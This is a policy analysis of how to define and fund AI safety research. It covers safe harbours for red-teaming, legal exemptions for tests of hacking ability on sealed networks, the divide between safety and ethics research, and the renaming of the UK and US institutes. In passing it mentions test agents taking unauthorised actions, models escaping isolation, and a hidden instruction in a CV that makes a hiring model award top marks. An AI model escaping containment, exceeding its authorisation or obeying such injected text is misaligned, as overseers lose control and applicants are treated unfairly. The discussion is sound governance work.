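*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers make two promises. A legal safe harbour would commit a company not to sue over good-faith safety research that followed the company's rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers from losing their accounts. Companies could let universities or other independent bodies decide who qualified, so that a company couldn't exclude its critics.

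US copyright law turned out to be a poor way to get this protection, because an exemption wouldn't stop a company from closing a researcher's account. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans people from bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software, and the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. Security researchers already had an exemption, but in October 2024 the Librarian, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, refused one for research on the trustworthiness of generative AI. The Register accepted that the research was important but found that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their platforms rather than from the ban.

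The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI creates a safe harbour for independent evaluators, but only for those to whom a company gives access. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically. In return, evaluators mustn't deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data or endanger the public, and they have to follow the company's disclosure procedure. The company normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days.

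A safe harbour is of little use to evaluators who cannot get access to a model, and companies can refuse access even to a government body. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute was not going to get access to new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

Restricted models also create a problem for people defending computer systems. Someone analysing malicious code after an attack may ask much the same questions as someone writing it, so a chatbot that refuses to help attackers may also refuse to help defenders. A developer can check who its users are and relax the safeguards for those it approves. The checks must be quick enough to help during an attack, and small organisations shouldn't need a personal contact at the company to pass them.

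### Three ways to draw the line

Suppose a legislature wants to make Proposal D easier to run by creating a legal exemption. The exemption would let the laboratory switch off a model's safeguards for the test and protect the laboratory from lawsuits over the developer's terms of use. The legislature could define the exempt work by its purpose, by where and how the laboratory does it, or by who does it.

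| Exempt work | Does Proposal D qualify? | How someone could abuse the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tests meant to prevent harm from AI | Yes, if the plan shows how a developer would use the result | A company trains its model to hack better and calls each training run a test |
| Tests on a sealed network with live monitoring | Yes, if the laboratory has checked the isolation | A company moves ordinary product development onto a sealed network |
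| Tests by approved laboratories | Only if the laboratory is on the list | An approved laboratory rents out its status, or the approver keeps critics off the list |

A rule based on purpose is the most flexible, because it can cover methods nobody has invented yet. But a regulator may have no evidence of the purpose except the company's own statement. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders criticising the AI Act because its most demanding duties already rest on companies' own declarations. The words "sole purpose" in Article 2(6) help a little, since evidence of a commercial use would defeat the claim. But they would also exclude a developer that ran Proposal D both to protect the public and to get its product approved for release, which is a common reason for running such tests.

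Where research takes place and what safeguards it uses are easier to inspect. The EU's chemicals law similarly limits tonnage and requires controlled conditions. For Proposal D, an inspector could look for a route to the internet and watch someone stop a run. The legislature would have to decide what happens when the isolation fails despite an honest effort. If the exemption depends on a written plan, a laboratory could qualify by writing a good one, even if its network isn't sealed. If the exemption depends on the network actually being sealed, a laboratory loses its protection when the isolation fails, which gives it a strong reason to check the network but also a reason to hide an escape.

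Approving people works best when the danger depends on who holds the results. The approver can look at a laboratory's record, and removing a name from the approved list is quicker than proving bad intent in court. But approval is weak evidence that a particular test is safe. Almost any list would have included the UK AI Security Institute, and its agents still took unauthorised actions during testing in 2026. A list also favours established institutions, so a new group with a better method could wait months for permission.

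A combined rule would be harder to abuse. The legislature could exempt tests of dangerous abilities if they run on a sealed network with live monitoring, and require prior approval only when the model's safeguards are off. To deal with relabelling, it could deny the exemption to any run whose results the company uses to train a more capable model. Inspectors could check training records for this, which is easier than proving what the company intended.

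The legislature should also lift only the duties that get in the way of the research. The laboratory in Proposal D needs permission to attack a practice network with an unprotected model, but it doesn't need to be excused from reporting an escape or compensating a company whose real systems the model damages. Keeping those duties would let the laboratory run the test while giving it a financial reason to seal the network well. The legislature could set a much larger penalty for concealing an escape than for having one, so that laboratories don't gain by hiding escapes.

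## Handling disputes over which harms belong in scope

People who agree on who should write a definition, how to vote on it and which legal duties to lift can still disagree about which harms the research has to address. Much of the disagreement is about work like Proposal C, the bias audit of a hiring model.

### Present harms or catastrophic ones

Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's work on a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, is a prominent advocate of a broad scope. In a 2023 article in *Science*, Nelson and the philosopher Seth Lazar pointed to years of research showing that unchecked digital technologies had helped people "pursue power and profit at the expense of human rights". They argued that these technologies also harm democracy and social justice, and that "making advanced AI safe means understanding and mitigating risks to those values".

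Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, made a similar case around the time of the Bletchley Park summit. She asked whether an abusive partner's threat to use explicit deepfake photographs of a woman was "not existential for her". Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, takes this as a question about whose safety counts. Extinction would affect everyone, but a hiring algorithm's mistakes fall mostly on particular groups and can happen while the system is working normally. Some advocates add that attention to unlikely future disasters draws money and talent away from helping people whom AI already harms.

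Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction from AI for well over a decade, wants separate names for stopping AI from killing everyone and getting banks' models to make fair loans. "AI extinction risk and AI bias risk are different risks," he told Albergotti (2024) for *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, said it was "better to just be more precise about the concerns that you have".

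One concern is that a programme covering both present harms and possible catastrophes could easily drift towards present harms, because they produce complaints, court cases and headlines, while a catastrophe that hasn't happened produces none. Extinction would be irreversible, whereas an employer can withdraw a biased model and compensate the applicants. Albergotti also worries that people working on bioweapons risks will be drawn into political disputes about which ethnicities an image generator should depict.

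These are good reasons for separate names and budgets, but they don't show that a bias audit is a poor use of money or that only one side is entitled to use the word "safety". Aguirre's advice about precision applies equally to extinction risk.

Both sides also cite the history of the term. According to Albergotti, a small group worried about catastrophe used "AI safety" for most of the previous decade, while people who studied bias saw themselves as working in another field. Nelson replies that academics and technology companies' trust and safety teams always used a broad definition, and that the UK's institute tried to narrow it. Yudkowsky suspects some bias researchers of stretching the term to end work on extinction. A funder can expect each side to see any boundary as an attempt to exclude it, and doesn't have to decide whose account of the past is right.

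### How far apart the two camps are

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the divide between the two fields. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms. They then used a language model to remove papers that were not mainly about either field, which left 6,442. They classified the 2,874 papers that matched only safety terms as pure safety, the 2,959 that matched only ethics terms as pure ethics, and the other 609 as mixed.

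They then linked authors who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. In this network of 4,564 people, 83.1% of the links joined two members of the same camp. If researchers ignored the divide when choosing co-authors, the figure would be about half, since the camps are similar in size.

The 83.1% figure should be read with caution, because Roytburg and Miller classed 51% of these authors as mixed. They also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' ties and 68.2% of ethics researchers' ties stayed within their own camp. For every 100 ties between the camps, those shares imply about 277 ties within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 ties, or 83.1%, are within a camp. This calculation works only with two groups, so it must have either dropped the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a camp.

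If the original labels applied, dropping authors with both safety and ethics papers can't be the explanation. A joint paper counts on both co-authors' records, so someone with only safety papers can't have a co-author with only ethics papers, and there would be no ties between the camps. The network must have used looser labels, and assigning the mixed authors differently could give a very different percentage.

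Some other results point to a milder divide. Chains of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels were randomly shuffled. But such chains connected only 15.0% of pairs within ethics, so a typical ethics researcher was slightly easier to reach from the safety camp than from the ethics camp. This suggests that ethics researchers are loosely connected to one another as well as separated from safety researchers.

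Roytburg and Miller also emphasise that a few people connect the two camps. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. With the safety and ethics labels shuffled, the figure was 86.4%, so most of this concentration comes from the structure of the co-author network rather than the divide between the camps.

Sorting by keyword can put papers in the wrong camp. In a test on 225 papers hand-labelled by the researchers, the word lists identified 91% of safety papers and 80% of ethics papers, but had false-positive rates of 41% and 56%. The language model removed many of these mistakes, and its results closely matched those of two human checkers. But it only filtered which papers stayed in the collection, and the keywords still determined the camp. "Interpretability" and "validation" were on the safety list, so a paper on unfair loan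 decisions that used either word, but none of the listed ethics phrases, would count as pure safety.

Sorting papers by venue has a different weakness, because a paper's topic may not match the field its venue is assigned to. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers came from the proceedings of two conferences, AIES and FAccT. The safety papers came from the same researchers' earlier review and from a list of 35 laboratories and some individual researchers. A FAccT paper on getting past a chatbot's safeguards would therefore count as ethics, while an AI company's paper on discrimination could count as safety.

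Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found seven kinds of risk that both the AI safety and AI ethics literatures study, including unreliable benchmarks, models nobody can explain and malicious use. The two fields' abstracts also became more alike over the years, though AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike. The fields differed more in their methods. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects, which safety researchers almost never do, while only safety researchers monitored models' written reasoning.

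Together, the two studies are fair evidence that many researchers work mainly with others in their own camp, but weak evidence that the two camps are completely separate. The large group of mixed authors is somewhat reassuring for anyone appointing a panel. If even half of them really work on both subjects, over a thousand people could explain one camp's views to the other.

### What counts as harm

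Safety engineers in aviation, nuclear power and similar industries had a working definition of harm long before disputes over AI harms began. They call a system safe if its risk of harm, which combines likelihood and severity, is acceptable. Harm has traditionally meant physical damage to people or property and, more recently, to the environment. Few people object to preventing such damage, and inspectors can usually see and count it.

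Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) would include psychological harm in the scope of AI safety. In *Risk of What?*, they define it as emotional or mental suffering or distress. This threshold is low, but a chatbot that briefly frustrates its users could still be safe, because the risk would be acceptable. They cite a case in which Google's Gemini told a user "Please die", and a study in which AI text tools encouraged eating disorders in response to 23% of test prompts. The UK's Online Safety Act, which defines harm as "physical or psychological", also gives them a legal precedent.

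They argue that existing engineering methods can handle this addition, and they illustrate this with a bow-tie diagram. An engineer puts the unwanted event, such as abusive output, in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Measures that prevent the event go between the causes and the event, and measures that limit the damage go between the event and the consequences. For example, more adversarial testing might help prevent abusive output, and a limit on how long people can use the chatbot might reduce the damage.

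Fearnley and colleagues would not add systemic harms, such as discrimination or the erosion of democracy, to the scope of AI safety. These harms depend on politics, culture and economics over long periods, so safety engineers can't estimate their risk with current methods. Including them would also require safety engineers to prevent almost every bad outcome. Fearnley and colleagues assign such harms to AI ethics, which they think also covers physical and psychological harm.

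The first objection is weak against Proposal C. The non-profit could test a hiring model for discrimination by feeding it 1,000 pairs of CVs and get a result the same day, even though nobody can easily calculate how much the model adds to inequality over 20 years. The second objection is harder to dismiss, because a drafter who includes discrimination has to explain why privacy or job losses should be excluded.

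Psychological harm might also bring the audit back into scope. Fearnley and colleagues suppose that people whom AI systems falsely accused of debt suffered some distress, and a rejected job applicant might too. But most applicants never learn that a model marked them down for their name. It would be odd to fund the audit only for the few who find out, when the others lost out on the job too.

Later in 2025, two of these researchers, Fearnley and Habli, took a different approach in a paper for the AIES conference. They traced how the meaning of safety had expanded but declined to defend any single definition. Systemic injustice and extinction by a rogue AI are both new concerns compared with those of traditional safety engineering, so neither camp can cite that discipline in support of its position.

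Fearnley and Habli think the expansion encourages people to look at how different risks interact. They think it could also improve safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, because developers would have to state which harms they had considered and for whom they had reduced the risk. They also see drawbacks, including disputes within the field and the danger that the term becomes too broad to be useful. They ask researchers and policymakers to be explicit about which meaning they use. This is sensible advice for anyone writing a paper, but it doesn't tell a funder which meaning to choose.

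### From safety to security

The UK and the US both renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025. The British institute's original remit, which Fearnley and Habli quote, listed "biased outputs and reasoning, and systemic discrimination" among the properties relevant to safety. When it became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and a new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse.

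Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, defended the change as a logical next step that would protect the public from people who use AI against them. He also said the institute's work wouldn't change. That was probably mostly true for researchers who tested models for dangerous abilities, but it offered little reassurance to anyone hoping for help with a project like Proposal C.

"Security" is also ambiguous. The experts in Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* agreed that AI security means protecting models from outside threats such as hacking and data theft. The British government mostly used the word to mean protecting the country from what people do with models. An agent that breaks out of a test on its own doesn't fit either meaning well, so a drafter has good reason to name the harms even when the title includes "security".

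The American institute's mandate was very broad in 2024, ranging from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills, as Albergotti noted. In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST, the standards agency that housed the institute, had sent its outside partners a new cooperation agreement. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, and it asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". Bias stayed in the American remit, but the government replaced one kind, unfair treatment of groups, with another, political slant in a model's answers.

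In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that such standards would no longer hold innovators back. The new centre was to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems.

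By late 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute still had "security" in its name, but it wrote on its website of making advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial". In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) presented AI risk as a matter of national defence. The AI minister's speech on the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), referred to both safety and security in its title.

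The institute's concerns also go well beyond ordinary security. On 29 November, the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, whose office published the letter the next day. The Danish journalist Fischer-Nielsen (2026), in *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden*, connected the letter with a recent advance in AI and the risk that people could lose control. The institute still runs the Alignment Project, which funds research that most people would call AI safety.

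The institute's authority remains limited because companies can still refuse to share their models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them, and access resumed only after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe the institute as a security research body and think giving it a wider role would take a deliberate political decision.

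In October, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) mentioned working with a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", which is probably the American centre under a third name.

Both camps can find support in these events. Albergotti had warned in 2024 that a broad definition would expose safety work to toxic politics, and the following year an American minister attacked earlier AI policy as censorship. The work on weapons and cyberattacks survived. But the new administration opposed most AI regulation, so a narrower institute might have been treated the same way. Advocates of a broad scope had feared that governments would drop social harms once they concentrated on the worst outcomes, and this is roughly what happened to bias in Britain.

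### Four ways of dealing with the divide

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways people handle the tension between AI ethics and AI safety, including radical confrontation and disengagement. In radical confrontation, each side tries to discredit the other. This can expose hidden assumptions, such as whose evidence counts, but it often ends in personal attacks that put off newcomers. In disengagement, people avoid the subject and continue their technical work, so the disagreement remains and later resurfaces in a policy decision.

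Compartmentalised coexistence is more polite, with the two groups sharing a conference or a committee and each presenting its priorities, but nobody asks how these fit together. As a result, both groups can overlook problems that involve them both. Suppose an applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction that makes the hiring model give it top marks. The ethics group may see this as a security flaw and the safety group may see it as a hiring problem, so neither studies it.

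Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer critical bridging, in which the groups map their disagreements openly and work together where they can. They focus on shared problems and leave aside the harder task of reconciling the groups' values. A panel could, for example, have a discrimination lawyer and a security engineer design one test of the hiring model that covers both unequal scores and hidden instructions.

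Bridging can improve the discussion before a decision about scope, but it can't resolve every disagreement. Someone still has to decide the remaining disputes, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave open how to do so. For instance, ethics reviewers might want a developer to release a model so that outsiders can audit it, while safety reviewers want to keep it away from criminals. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also acknowledge that confrontation may be more useful where a compromise would weaken the rules.

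### The drafter's options

| Option | What happens to Proposal C | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One broad definition | It competes with every other kind of safety research | Reviewers must weigh a biased model against a possible catastrophe, with no agreed rule |
| Separate tracks | It competes with other work on present harms | Someone has to fix each budget, and some projects fit neither track |
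| A stated priority order | It is eligible but may never reach the front of the queue | Applicants write proposals that have no chance |
| A narrow scope with its exclusions listed | It is out, and the non-profit knows at once | The harm goes unstudied if nobody else funds the work |

A broad definition is the easiest to agree on, because everyone can find their own concern in it. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", a term that lets different communities cooperate without agreeing on its exact meaning. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the term this way, to cover civil rights, lost jobs and biological weapons. The Safety Conception is similarly broad. A broad definition works for a statement of principles, but a funder that adopts one only postpones the dispute until reviewers have to rank proposals against each other.

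Suppose a fund has £10 million and each project costs £500,000, so it can support 20 projects. The good applications include 40 on catastrophic risk and 10 for bias audits. Under a strict priority order with catastrophe first, all 20 grants go to work on catastrophic risk. A narrow scope that excludes bias audits leads to the same 20 grants, but spares ten teams from writing proposals that had no chance. A funder that expects this outcome should be honest and choose the narrow scope.

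With separate tracks and an 80–20 split, the fund would support 16 projects on catastrophic risk and 4 bias audits, and Proposal C would have a real chance. The four catastrophic-risk projects that would otherwise have ranked 17th to 20th would go unfunded, and whoever sets the split would have to defend it. A single split is easier to defend in public than dozens of separate judgements by reviewers who each weigh the harms differently.

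A milder priority order can still be useful. If the funder cares most about catastrophic risk, it could add 5 points out of 100 to applications on that harm, so that an excellent bias audit would still outscore a mediocre study of catastrophic risk. It should publish the bonus in the call for proposals, because a secret one would look like favouritism.

A narrow scope suits specialist bodies, but it leaves gaps. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, dealt mainly with incidents that cause mass casualties or enormous financial damage. Wang points out that a model could satisfy that bill and still fail the White House blueprint's test of safety, which covers discrimination. A list of exclusions makes such gaps visible. The Singapore Consensus, for example, openly excludes systems that do only one job. The list should also give the reason for each exclusion, so that a non-profit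 seeking funding can apply elsewhere if another programme pays for the work, or argue its case if the body doesn't consider the harm a safety problem.

For a public funder with a general remit, separate tracks are probably the best choice. They keep work on rare catastrophes from being crowded out by more familiar problems, and still let the funder treat discrimination as a harm. To avoid the weakness of coexistence, a few reviewers should sit on both panels, and the funder could reserve perhaps 5% of the budget for projects that belong to both tracks, such as the test with hidden instructions in CVs.

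Applicants will still dispute individual decisions. Someone who wasn't on the original panel should hear the complaint and first find out what the disagreement is about. If the panel thought the hiring model harmed nobody, the non-profit can send evidence of harm. If the panel accepted the harm but valued other work more, more evidence is unlikely to help, and the non-profit needs to know who set the priorities and when they will next be reviewed. The funder should publish the complaint and the answer, without confidential details, so that future applicants with similar projects can judge whether to apply.
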